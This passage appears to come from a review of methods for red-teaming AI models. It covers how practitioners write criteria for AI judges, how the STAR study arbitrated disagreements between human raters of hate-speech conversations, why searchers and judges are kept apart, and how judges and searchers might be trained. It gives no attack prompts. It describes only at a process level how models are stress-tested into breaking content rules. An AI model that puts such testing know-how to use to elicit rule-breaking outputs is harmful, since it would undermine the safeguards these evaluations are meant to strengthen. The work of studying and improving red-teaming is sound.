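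People who write such criteria may not mean the same thing by them. Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *EvalAssist*, had 15 practitioners at IBM write criteria for an AI judge to apply to ordinary outputs, not red-teaming results. When assessing whether an email about an office party was inclusive, some participants wanted it to mention the holidays of many cultures, while others wanted it to mention none. A later paper on the same tool, *EvalAssist* (2025), reports that some users wrote criteria that fitted a single example too closely, and others left key terms for the AI to interpret.

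Ashktorab and colleagues also compared two formats, in which participants wrote either a rubric for scoring each output or a general criterion for choosing the better of two. With the rubric, participants tested their criteria more often and found the AI's explanations more helpful. However, the study measured how much participants agreed with the AI judge, not whether either was right, and some participants changed their own verdicts along the way. A team refining its criteria should therefore write down its verdicts on a few outputs before seeing the AI's.

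### Arbitrating disagreements

In STAR, two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from the model definitely breaking the rule to definitely not breaking it, and explained their ratings. If the ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings.

Agreement between judges was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa) of 0.50. Some of the disagreement came from unclear instructions. For example, judges differed on whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rule. An organiser can settle that question once, in writing, instead of sending each story to an arbitrator.

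Other disagreements depended on who was judging. Judges from the group under attack said the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other judges. They more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes, which outsiders may not have recognised. They may have been better at spotting hate speech, or they may have needed less evidence to call something hateful. We can't tell which, because there was no independent answer to check against. For stereotypes, the difference was small and not significant. Having members of a group write the prompts aimed at it also made no significant difference to the hit rate, so matching people to groups seems more useful for judging conversations than for writing prompts.

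Weidinger and colleagues describe the arbitrators' reasoning as thoughtful, and their examples support this. But they didn't compare arbitration with a simple majority vote, so it is unclear whether arbitration makes the final verdicts more consistent. Its clearest advantage is the written record, which an organiser can use to find rules that need work.

### Keeping the two phases apart

If definitions of harm do reduce the number of finds, a team can still use them by giving them only to the judges. Red-teamers would submit anything that looked wrong, and judges would apply the definitions afterwards. Some submissions would turn out to be harmless, but these would only take up the judges' time, whereas judges can't assess a fault that nobody reported. Red-teamers would still need limits on what they may do, and enough context to know what the system is for.

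The judges should also be different people from the searchers, as they were for each conversation in STAR, because someone who has spent an hour trying to produce a fault has a motive to see one. Since judging is a form of output review, the evidence on independent judgments and known test cases applies to it fairly directly. The evidence supports assigning areas to searchers when an organiser needs to be sure that people test particular risks. Searchers should still have some unassigned time, because no experiment has shown that assigned areas help people find faults that the organiser hasn't thought of.

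None of these studies tested bias training on searchers or judges. Practice at testing hypotheses could help with confirmation bias, but it may do less for a red-teamer who keeps using an approach that works, because they aren't misreading any evidence. They repeat the approach because it has a high hit rate. A new assignment or a reward for finding new kinds of fault addresses that more directly than a course on bias.

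Training looks more promising for judges who work with AI labels. In the *Vipera* study, many people noticed errors in the AI's picture labels, but only about half of them tried to correct them, and many ended up trusting the wrong results. Practice on labels with known errors might reduce this, although the Berlin experiments suggest that it would help only with the kinds of error practised. Researchers could easily test this by randomly assigning judges to practice or no practice, then giving everyone the same mix of harmful and harmless responses some weeks later. To test training for searchers, they would have to plant faults in a model and count how many different ones each group found.
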